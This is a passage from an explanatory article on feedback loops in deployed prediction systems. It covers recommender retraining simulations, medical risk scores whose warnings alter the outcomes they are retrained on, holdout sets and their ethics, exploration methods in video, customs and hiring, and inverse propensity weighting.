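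The algorithm matters too, but its effect depends on the setting. LightGCN, which learns from a network of people and the items they choose, more than doubled the similarity between customers in the 2025 Amazon simulation. When Weng and colleagues used it to recommend restaurants in Boston, it left fewer venues without visitors than any of their four main algorithms. This evidence does not justify a general claim that recommender loops narrow or widen consumption. The two shop simulations also vary the amount of recommendation but do not compare retraining with no retraining, so they cannot isolate the effect of retraining.

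### A simulated city with a frozen model

Weng and colleagues isolate this feedback, at least in a simulation. They used the phone location records of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago metropolitan areas. The simulated residents keep their real schedules, but each time they eat out, they choose from up to 20 venues that the recommender suggests, all within a realistic distance and with room for another customer. Every week for about three years, the recommender retrains on the previous four months of visits, including those it caused.

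The control is the same algorithm trained once, on the original visits, and then frozen. Everything else stays the same. In the last six months of the Boston simulation, the two versions produced these results:

| Algorithm ranks venues by | Venues with no visits, retrained weekly | Venues with no visits, frozen | Income segregation, retrained weekly | Income segregation, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
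| The resident's own past visits | 45.8% | 15.1% | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Similarity to venues they have visited | 21.0% | 5.1% | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Visits by similar people | 61.8% | 19.3% | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| Where everyone tends to go next | 47.1% | 12.0% | 0.182 | 0.209 |

A venue counts as having no visits if no simulated resident went there in the previous three months. The segregation index is 0 for someone who spends equal time around people from all four income groups and 1 for someone who meets only one group. The index was 0.291 for the real visits.

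When the algorithm ranks venues by what similar people visited, 61.8% of venues go unvisited, and retraining accounts for 42.5 percentage points of that, or 69%. Across all four algorithms and areas, retraining's share ranges from 55% to 75%. As with the cooking videos, a venue that receives no visits for four months disappears from the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose all their visits.

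Retraining raised segregation when the algorithm relied on each resident's own history, which kept sending people back to familiar places, and lowered it when the algorithm relied more on other people's visits. The algorithm that best predicted past visits was also the most segregating in all four areas, so a company that chose an algorithm only by testing it on old data would have picked that one.

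Weng and colleagues also tried giving less popular venues a higher rank. In Boston, this cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75%, while accuracy on past visits fell by no more than 15%. A version that matched each resident's previous taste for unpopular venues had little effect, because most residents had rarely visited such places.

The frozen model is a good control for retraining as a whole, but it differs from the retrained model in two ways. Its training data excludes visits that it caused and always includes the original visits. The retrained model discards data older than four months, so some venues may vanish because the visits to them are too old to be included. A model retrained every week on the same amount of data, but from residents who had not followed recommendations, would separate the two effects.

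The larger limitation is that the residents are simulated. In the main results they follow the recommender on every trip, and when Weng and colleagues made them follow it less often in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited. Real diners hear about restaurants from friends, notice them on the street and get bored with the same place, and a restaurant that is losing customers can advertise or cut its prices. Any of these would bring visits back into the data. The unvisited venues in the simulation may also still have customers, because the count leaves out tens of thousands of other people in the location records whose visits the recommender does not influence. A restaurant app could measure the effect on real diners by giving one random group recommendations from a frozen model and another random group recommendations from a model retrained only on that second group's visits.

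## What happens when a medical warning changes the outcome it predicted?

Lenders and recommenders don't see outcomes for the options they reject, but a hospital can record what happens to every patient, whatever its model predicted. However, doctors act on predictions, and their treatment can change the outcome that the hospital records and later uses for training. The resulting loop can be damping or amplifying, depending on whether predicting a bad outcome leads to more treatment or less.

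### How good treatment hides a risk

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and doctors give extra care to anyone at 20% or more. Without extra care, 400 of 1,000 patients with a certain combination of illnesses would be admitted. The first version of the model learned from records that predate its use, so it correctly estimates their risk at 40%. The doctors give these patients extra care, and only 100 are admitted.

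The next model trains on that year's records, in which such patients had a 10% admission rate. It gives the next 1,000 of them a score of 10%, nobody offers them extra care, and 400 end up in hospital. A third model, trained on those results, estimates the risk at 40% again. The loop is damping, as it can be when patrols deter the crimes an algorithm predicted, but every second group of patients goes without the extra care that reduces admissions.

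Retraining would have seemed reasonable to the hospital, because the first model predicted 40% and the records showed 10%. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that prompt the most successful treatment can look the least accurate. A change in the patient population could cause the same fall in accuracy, and retraining would then be the right response.

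Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved where repeated retraining of this kind leads. Let $\rho_t$ be the score that version $t$ of a model gives to one type of patient, and let $h(\rho)$ be the risk that remains after doctors have responded to a score of $\rho$. If each version fits the latest records perfectly, then

$$\rho_{t+1} = h(\rho_t)$$

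Higher scores prompt more care, so $h$ falls as $\rho$ rises, and exactly one score correctly predicts its own result. If the slope of $h$ at that score is −1 or below, the scores end up swinging between two values. If doctors respond more gradually, the scores can converge. For example, if care increases in proportion to the score, so that $h(\rho) = 0.4 - 0.6\rho$, successive versions give scores of 40%, 16%, 30.4% and 21.8%, and eventually settle at 25%.

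The settled score is accurate, since patients who score 25% receive moderate care and 25% of them end up in hospital. But the first version scored the same patients at 40%, so they received more care and only 16% ended up in hospital. Collecting more data would not help, because the proof assumes a perfect fit. Liley and colleagues also construct an example in which the fitting method improves from one version to the next while performance in use gets worse.

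Hospital records contain hints of this effect. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to test how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, although a low level can signal a haemorrhage, which doctors can treat. Age, which they can't treat, was a far stronger predictor. The researchers infer that effective treatment had broken the link between haemoglobin and death. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group whose anaemia went untreated, and much anaemia is long-standing and poses no immediate danger. The study also involved no deployed model or retraining.

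A damping loop requires treatment that works, and hospitals cannot assume that it will. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In both trials, the alerts changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. At non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the control group. A model retrained on those records would not have learned that flagged patients were safe. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) finds that many AI warning systems have not reduced deaths and that only a few randomised trials provide rigorous evidence.

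### When a poor prognosis means less treatment

Doctors sometimes use a prediction to decide who should be spared a treatment, or refused one that is scarce. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most from it.

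To see why the model can still look good, suppose the two types of tumour are equally common and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor gets a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

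| | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, when everyone gets radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, when only slow-growing tumours get it | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The AUC rises because using the model makes the worse-off group die sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found increases of more than 0.1 without assuming extreme treatment effects.

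A rising AUC can be a good sign. If the centre had previously treated nobody, then used the model to offer an effective treatment to patients with a good prognosis, the gap would have widened because those patients lived longer. The AUC can also fall because doctors used the model to treat high-risk patients successfully. Van Amsterdam and colleagues can tell these cases apart in their simple setting, which has two types of patient and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. Most hospitals' earlier policies, however, were less uniform.

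A calibration check, which compares predicted and actual rates, would reveal the harm in this example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But if the centre treats the mismatch as a fault in the model and retrains it, the new version will predict 30%, which matches the records, and the centre will continue to deny these patients radiotherapy based on its predictions.

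Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example from intensive care. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If the technology later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would not find out.

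The hospital's records are more misleading than those of the lender that refuses all recent immigrants, because the hospital's records contain deaths that appear to confirm the prediction.

Some doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to keep patients with a poor prognosis from undergoing treatment that is unlikely to help. Withholding treatment may well be the right decision for many of them. Neither paper documents a hospital that withheld treatment because of a model's prediction and then retrained the model on the resulting deaths.

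### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Akhil Vaid and colleagues published a simulation of model retraining in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess, a medical centre in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. The admissions were real, but the researchers simulated how using the predictions would change the data.

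Researchers first simulated a hospital that used a model to predict deaths and then retrained it once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged. If specificity had started at 80%, it would have fallen to between 73% and 49%, and the model would have wrongly flagged 270 to 510 of every 1,000 surviving patients instead of 200.

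In the second scenario, the hospital used a model for kidney injury and later built a new one for deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so one model can distort the training data of another built later. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This effect occurs without retraining, so it isn't a data feedback loop.

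Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients' care was influenced by predictions. Without that information, developers cannot tell which outcomes a model may have changed.

There is much less evidence from live systems. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, as each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models in that time, so the study can show how performance shifts in use but not what retraining on the new records would have done. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that researchers rarely study retraining in medicine, which may partly explain why such evidence is scarce.

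### Scotland's emergency admission score

In Scotland, a new risk score was trained on data that its predecessor could have influenced. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. According to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (2024), scores range from 1 to 99. Public Health Scotland calculates them every month for almost the entire population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and may, for example, arrange closer follow-up for someone at high risk.

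Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and its formula stayed the same for about a decade. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 from the 2013–18 health records of 4.8 million people (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). The new version ranks patients better. Its 50,000 highest-risk patients included about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission or die than version 3's did.

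GPs had access to version 3 throughout the period these records cover. If they used it to keep high-risk patients out of hospital, version 4 will have learned to underestimate the risk of similar patients. The developers knew about this problem but could not measure it, because version 3 was available all over Scotland and there was no comparison group. The problem was smaller for version 3, because earlier versions covered under 30% of the population.

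The second of the four links clearly holds for SPARRA, because the records were used in training, but the first is unproven. Comparing versions 3 and 4 doesn't show whether the third holds. Their estimates often differ, but version 4's newer methods and more detailed data could also explain that. Where the estimates differed by more than ten percentage points, version 4's were closer to the actual admission rates. But GPs could already act on version 3 when those admissions happened, so version 4 would look more accurate whether it had estimated the underlying risk better or had only learned the effect of GPs' care.

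The same applies to a test of how the score's performance changes over time. A model trained on data up to 2014 performed about equally well in each later test up to 2017, but version 3 was in use the whole time.

As a precaution, Liley and colleagues propose giving GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. If version 3 gives a patient 40% and version 4 gives 10% because GPs have been treating such patients successfully, the GP still sees 40%. This makes the scores slightly less accurate overall, since some patients really are at lower risk than version 3 estimates. It also relies on version 3 remaining roughly accurate. If the untreated risk has risen to 60% since 2012, the GP still sees 40%. A future version 5 would also train on records influenced by both scores.

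It is unclear whether GPs will receive the combined score. The Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a web page by some of the developers, describes version 4 as replacing version 3 across the country.

### How many patients to leave unscored

In their 2020 paper, Liley and colleagues suggested another solution, which is to keep a holdout population of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would have without the model, and the next version trains only on their data. That version therefore learns to predict the risk under ordinary care, which is what doctors need to know when deciding whether to do more.

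Hospitals cannot get the same data from patients who had a score but received no extra treatment, because those patients differ from the ones who were treated. Doctors chose not to give them extra treatment, often for reasons missing from the records. Recording every treatment would help, but it is often hard to tell how much a score influenced a decision.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the holdout should be. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate for everyone else. If it is too large, many patients miss out on a useful score. With $N$ patients in total and $n$ in the holdout, the total cost is

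$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for an unscored patient and $k_2(n)$ the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ people. The cost can be anything the health service wants to minimise, such as the number of patients who fall ill. If $k_2(n) = c + a/n$, so that the score approaches its best possible performance $c$ as the holdout grows, setting the derivative to zero gives

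$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1 - c}}$$

A population a hundred times larger therefore needs a holdout only ten times larger. The holdout should be smaller when patients lose more by going unscored, because $k_1 - c$ is then larger.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues made this calculation for a pre-eclampsia score, not for SPARRA. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They imagined a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model updated every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per update. Both inside and outside the holdout, the 10% of women who seem to be at highest risk receive aspirin. The best holdout size was 10,271 pregnancies, or about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 8,100 to 12,400.

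Under this plan, the whole population would have about 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia in five years. A second estimation method gave a holdout of 13,313 and almost the same number of cases, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a slightly large holdout, because the number of cases can rise faster below the best size than above it. They had no access to the score's original data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with $n$, so the result is an illustration.

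The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm to women in the holdout. The paper gives the risk of pre-eclampsia for unscored women as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, and its totals imply a risk of about 2.04% for women with a score. The 10,271 unscored pregnancies would therefore include roughly 17 to 32 cases that the score could have prevented.

### The ethical objection

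Those women would bear a risk for the benefit of others, probably without having agreed to it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a doctor should use all the helpful information available for each patient, and that a patient who doesn't know about the holdout would reasonably expect a score. Clinical trials can usually justify withholding a treatment because nobody yet knows whether it works, but a health service that is already using a score presumably believes it helps.

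Asking for consent would weaken the method, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Consent also would not justify serious harm.

The main reply is that every alternative also harms patients. If the health service never updates the model, it may become less accurate as the population changes, and if it retrains on treated patients, the model may underestimate risk across the whole population. Patients left unscored in a holdout can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to use a holdout. But they compare total harm, and someone who thinks doctors owe each patient their best care need not accept that a lower total justifies giving some patients less.

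Chislett and colleagues think the case for a holdout depends on the score. They consider one easier to defend for SPARRA, where the danger is rarely immediate and the score is a small part of a GP's decision. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient whose warning is missed could die within hours, and patients in that condition are too ill to consent.

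Assigning whole GP practices to the holdout at random would give everyone in a practice the same care and stop GPs from applying what they had learned from scored patients to unscored ones. But a patient's care would then depend on where they live, and the chosen practices might not represent the country.

For SPARRA, the comparison with clinical trials may be closer than Chislett and colleagues suggest. SPARRA's developers say the score's real-world effectiveness still needs evaluation. If GPs prevent few admissions by responding to the score, patients in a holdout lose little by going unscored, but the holdout is also hardly needed, because retraining on everyone's records does little damage. The more admissions GPs prevent, the more useful the holdout becomes and the more the patients in it lose. Comparing admissions between scored patients and a randomly chosen holdout would measure this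 effect directly.

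## Does exploration break the loop, and what does it cost?

Lenders and video platforms can explore to fill gaps in their data, but they usually have to accept worse results now to get better data later.

### Three ways to explore

Suppose a platform has to choose between two videos. It has shown video A 100 times, and 30 viewers liked it. It has shown video B only four times, and one viewer liked it. A greedy system compares 30% with 25% and shows only A from then on. It collects no more data on B, so its estimate for B stays at 25% even if 40% of viewers would like it.

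Under random exploration, the system picks one of the two videos at random for a fixed share of views, say 10%. B then gets 5% of views, so each showing of B has a propensity of 0.05. B keeps getting this share even after thousands of views have shown that it is worse, unless engineers lower the exploration rate.

Upper-confidence-bound choice gives each video the benefit of the doubt. The system adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and shows the video with the highest total. One simple version uses

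$$\hat p + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of viewers who liked the video and $n$ the number of times the system has shown it. A scores 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39, and B scores 0.25 + 0.42 = 0.67, so the system shows B. If 25% of viewers continue to like B, its score drops below A's after about 37 views in total, and the system goes back to A. If the share rises to 40%, B stays ahead. Practical systems use sturdier formulas, because this one gives no allowance to a video that nobody has liked yet.

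Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses at random, weighted by the evidence. For each video, the system randomly draws a possible rate, with rates that fit the data better more likely to be drawn, and it shows the video with the higher draw. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the draws come from a beta distribution with parameters 31 and 71 for A, and 2 and 4 for B, so the system shows B 52% of the time.

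The last column below shows what happens once B has had 40 views and 10 likes, with A's record unchanged.

| Method | Chance that B is shown next | Chance after 40 views of B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Random exploration on 10% of views | 5% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 52% | about 30% |

Upper-confidence-bound selection is deterministic, so every action it chooses has a propensity of one. Analysts therefore can't reweight its log, although they can reweight those of the other two methods.

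A method can also earn well while learning little about most of its options. Baeza-Yates and Delnevo (2022), in *Exploration Trade-offs in Web Recommender Systems*, simulated 100 customers and 100 coupons using purchase data from a Japanese website. After 5,000 rounds per customer, the upper-confidence-bound method had earned 159 million yen, about three quarters of what a seller who knew every purchase rate would have earned. But its errors in estimating those rates added up to 64% of the rates' true total. Offering coupons at random cut the errors to 42% but earned less than 4 million yen. Thompson sampling learned about as much as random choice but earned only 11.5 million yen, perhaps because 5,000 rounds were too few for it to settle on the best of so many coupons.

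Insurers have a similar problem, since they learn whether a claim was fraudulent only by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proves that an insurer can update its model without correcting for selection, as long as it selects claims using only what it has recorded. However, correct updating doesn't help with claims the insurer never investigates. In the paper's simulations, always investigating the most suspicious claims could leave the model permanently wrong about what predicts fraud.

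Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. A claim at 50% is ten times as likely to be investigated as a claim at 5%, which still has some chance of being chosen. The method appeared to find the true pattern in the simulations, though the general conditions for its success remain a conjecture. Thompson sampling could be slow to learn about claims with a low probability of fraud.

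### Live tests on a video platform

An ordinary A/B test tends to underestimate the benefit of exploration. Suppose a platform tries out new cooking videos on 1% of its users, finds one that they love, and then recommends it to everyone. The 1% were also shown all the videos that failed, while the other 99% get the same benefit without seeing the failures. A comparison between the two groups captures all of the harm from exploring and almost none of the gain. Such tests often show that exploration has no effect on engagement or lowers it.

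Experiments published in 2024 avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users. They used the stricter form of data diversion, which divides the videos as well as the users, so if exploration in one group turned up a good video, only that group could benefit from it.

The researchers reserved places in the feed for new and little-seen videos. This exploration increased the number of videos that went on to collect 100 positive interactions by 119%, and the number that reached higher thresholds by about 50%.

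A wider catalogue is worthwhile only if it improves what people watch. To study this, the researchers removed part of the catalogue in a four-week test and used the results to link its size to users' long-term experience. The test is indirect, because the videos they removed may differ from those that exploration adds. Four weeks is also short for measuring a long-term effect.

They then tested a neural linear bandit on 0.3% of the platform's traffic for six weeks. This method fits a linear model to features that a deep neural network has already computed, and uses the linear model's uncertainty to guide exploration. The number of topics per user rose by 1.25%, and measures for fresh content improved by about 1 to 3%.

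These are live results from randomised groups, but they measure the catalogue and its audience and do not show that retraining on the new data made the model less biased. A video that has just collected 100 likes may rank higher simply because the system uses like counts as an input, even without retraining. A direct test would train one model with the exploratory data and one without, then compare their predictions on randomly chosen videos.

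### Replaying old records

Researchers can sometimes run that kind of comparison without a live system. In a method called replay, they apply a new decision rule to old records, reveal only the outcomes of the options it chooses, and retrain it on those outcomes. Replay works well only if the records include outcomes for the options the rule might choose.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, used records from a period when Yahoo showed news articles on its front page at random. They kept only the cases where a model's choice matched the article shown, which gave them the data the model would have collected if it had chosen the articles. They then trained and tested new models on that data.

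Bayesian personalised ranking scored 0.85 out of 1 on data it had collected itself and 0.22 when the articles were random. Part of the difference arises because clicks are easier to predict among a narrow set of articles. When the model picked articles by chance, with higher-scored articles more likely to be picked, more articles received attention and its own score fell to 0.80. A second algorithm's score fell from 0.80 to 0.58.

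The lower scores may be a good sign, although Jadidinejad and colleagues treat them as a loss of performance. Each model was tested on data based on its own choices, and exploration made that test more like the random one. But there is little evidence that exploration weakened the loop. For the first algorithm, the change is within the margin of error, and both scores remain far above 0.22.

### Customs inspections

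A much larger effect appeared in a replay of customs records. Customs officers learn whether goods were misdeclared only by inspecting them, and most offices inspect perhaps 1–5% of imports. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used several years of records from three African countries that had inspected almost all imports, so it could look up the result of nearly any inspection a model might have ordered.

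In the replay, a model chose which goods to inspect each week and then retrained on the results. The inspection rate started at 100% and fell to 10% over the first weeks. One version always chose the most suspicious goods, while another did so for 90% of its inspections and chose the rest at random. The table shows the extra duty each version raised towards the end of the replay, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

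| Data | No exploration | One inspection in ten at random |
|---|---|---|
| Country M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Country N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Country T | 15.6% | 56.7% |
| Artificial data | 30.3% | 29.1% |

Random inspections covered only about 1% of imports, so they could directly raise only about 1% of the available revenue. Nearly all the improvement in country T must therefore have come from the retrained model making better choices. This is good evidence for the third and fourth links, at least in replay, because the two versions differed only in how they chose a tenth of their training data.

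Trade in country T had changed quickly. For one type of goods, for example, a different country became the dominant source from 2017. The version without exploration kept selecting familiar importers for inspection and ended up choosing from only 1,392 of them. A version with exploration selected goods from nearly ten times as many.

Kim and colleagues trace one importer whose 59 shipments since 2015, eight of them fraudulent, had never been inspected in the replay. In August 2017, an exploratory inspection caught a small fraud. The updated model then flagged the importer's later, more valuable frauds, which the version without exploration never caught.

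Among the goods that only the version without exploration selected for inspection, 5.9% were fraudulent. The average for all imports in country T was 8.2%, so these selections were worse than random. This happened even though the model was retrained every week on more data of the same kind.

In countries M and N, where the old patterns continued to hold, exploration made almost no difference to revenue. The best amount of exploration ranged from 1% of inspections in country M to 30% in country T, and an office would have trouble knowing in advance which of the two it resembled.

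The replay can't show how importers would have reacted. They shipped these goods when officers were inspecting nearly everything, and some would presumably have cheated more if only a tenth of shipments were checked. Fraudsters might also have learned to imitate shipments the model rated low-risk, which would make unpredictable inspections more valuable than the replay suggests. Many customs offices already make some of their inspections random, so exploration is less unusual in customs than in lending.

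### Choosing whom to interview

Hiring data also has selective labels, because an employer learns whether an applicant is worth hiring only after an interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) replayed applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, interviewed about 5% of applicants, and hired about 10% of those interviewed.

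They trained a standard model on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired. They then applied it to the later applications, retraining it after every 100 applicants. A second model worked the same way but added an upper-confidence-bound bonus to each applicant's score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat p(x) + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar x)}$$

Here $x$ lists the applicant's features, such as degrees and work experience, $\bar x$ is the average applicant, and $V$ measures how much each feature varies in the training data. The bonus is largest for people who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the data. A theatre graduate in a pool of engineers might get a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the model collects results for similar people.

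| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models seem to choose better than the recruiters, but the exploring model appears to produce five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one. Even that gap is uncertain, because among applicants the company did interview, those favoured only by the exploring model were hired at least as often as those favoured only by the standard model.

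Most of the applicants the two models chose were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how they would have done, based on similar applicants who were interviewed. This would overestimate the models' performance if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that are missing from the data. To check, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Applicants who got past the strictest recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those who got past the most lenient, which suggests that recruiters had little insight beyond the data.

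A more serious weakness of the replay as a test of the feedback loop is that a model could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also chosen to interview. The company interviewed 2,275 people in the test period, of whom about 214 were Black or Hispanic. The exploring model chose about 553 Black or Hispanic applicants, so it could not learn from at least three fifths of these choices.

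In live use, the model would have received those results, and the bonuses would have shrunk faster. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees might then have fallen back or stayed high, depending on how well those interviewees did. As Li and colleagues note, gains that come only from the bonus won't last if the applicants turn out to be weaker. The 24.3% therefore shows whom an exploring model would select, but not how it would rate them after receiving their results.

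The 4.2% also doesn't establish that retraining pushed these applicants out. The standard model began with data shaped by the recruiters' past choices, and a copy that was never retrained might have chosen just as few. Whether an applicant was hired also depended on the judgement of the company's interviewers, so neither model could correct a bias that enters at that stage.

### Who bears the cost

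A viewer who dislikes an exploratory video loses a few seconds. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, measured how much exploration people will tolerate. They asked more than 600 people to choose a film from a mock streaming service that showed five recommendations at a time, zero to five of which were random.

According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, adding one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found the recommendations. With more than two, satisfaction dropped sharply. Clicks did too, so heavy exploration can also reduce the data it is supposed to collect.

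The study had real participants but used a mock service, and it did not follow them over months of use. With around 100 people for each number of random films, it could also have missed a small effect that would matter to a platform with a billion users. However, random films are close to the worst case, and a real system could explore with films that users have at least some chance of liking.

The downsides of exploration are harder to dismiss when the decision affects someone's money or job. The company in the hiring study had a fixed number of interviews, so every exploratory interview would have displaced another applicant, who would probably never know why. The company would have lost some of its interviewers' time but learned from the exploratory interviews.

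A customs search delays honest importers, and the public loses revenue if a fraudulent shipment gets through because officers were busy elsewhere. In country T, exploratory inspections brought in about $180 each on average, compared with roughly $1,400 for inspections of shipments the model flagged as suspicious. About 94% of the exploratory inspections found no fraud.

Those inspections still paid for themselves many times over. By Kim and colleagues' figures, the version with exploration raised about $535 million over the whole replay, compared with $155 million for the version without it. It also led to about 66,000 fewer fruitless inspections, because its other choices were much better. The remaining fruitless inspections were spread across far more importers, including many whom the other version would never have inspected.

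A lender can't count on such a bargain. Most of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell badly behind on their payments, which cost the company money and may have hurt the borrowers too. Later applicants, who took none of the risk, are the most likely to benefit from the data.

Lenders could limit the harm by keeping exploratory loans small. They could also offer them only to people just below the cut-off, but then they would learn nothing about anyone further down.

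How a system explores also affects who is harmed. A bonus for unusual applicants gives them an opportunity in hiring, but in fraud detection the same formula would direct investigators towards people with unusual records, including members of small minorities, even if they had done nothing suspicious. Revelas and colleagues point out that investigations also reduce customer satisfaction. This method would concentrate that harm on the people the insurer knows least about.

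Choosing the exploratory cases at random gives everyone the same chance of an unwanted check. In the customs replay, this lost very little revenue. In country T, random exploration raised 56.7% of the possible revenue, compared with 57.7% for the best method that targeted uncertain shipments.

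## Can recorded probabilities correct the data afterwards?

Exploration provides some data on options a system would normally avoid, but the system's usual choices still dominate the log. If the system recorded the probability of each decision, analysts can correct this imbalance later with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each record by one divided by that probability. This has the same effect as the rule that discards some of the crimes police discover.

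### A worked example

Suppose a news site can put article A or article B at the top of its homepage. Half of its 1,000 visitors are regulars, who click on a lot of articles, and half are new. The site shows A to 90% of regulars and B to the other 10%, chosen at random. It does the reverse for new visitors.

| Visitors | Article | Times shown | Clicks | Propensity | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
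| Regular | A | 450 | 225 | 0.9 | 250 |
| Regular | B | 50 | 30 | 0.1 | 300 |
| New | A | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| New | B | 450 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |

Of the people who saw A, 46% clicked, compared with 24% of those who saw B. A model trained on these totals would favour A, although B does better with both groups. A looks better only because the site showed it mainly to people who click a lot.

To estimate what would have happened if everyone had seen B, an analyst divides each click on B by its propensity, adds up the results and divides by all 1,000 visitors. This gives (300 + 100)/1,000, or 40%. The same calculation for A gives 30%. Both are the true rates. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, give the general formula:

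$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}\,\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the decision rule under evaluation, $x_i$ the features of case $i$, $a_i$ the decision the system took, $p_i$ its propensity and $r_i$ the outcome. The term in bold is 1 if the rule would have made the same decision and 0 otherwise. The same log can be used to evaluate many rules. According to Agarwal and colleagues' figures, evaluating a billion rules takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests.

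An analyst could also have compared regulars with regulars and new visitors with new ones, but only after realising that this distinction mattered. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, found a similar reversal in the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users clicked on the second ad more often when Bing expected the top ad to attract many clicks (7.5% against 6.2%). The pattern reversed after the researchers split the pages by how many clicks Bing expected for the second ad. Another factor that nobody had thought of could have reversed it again, but random choice with known probabilities removes this worry.

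### When one case outweighs the rest

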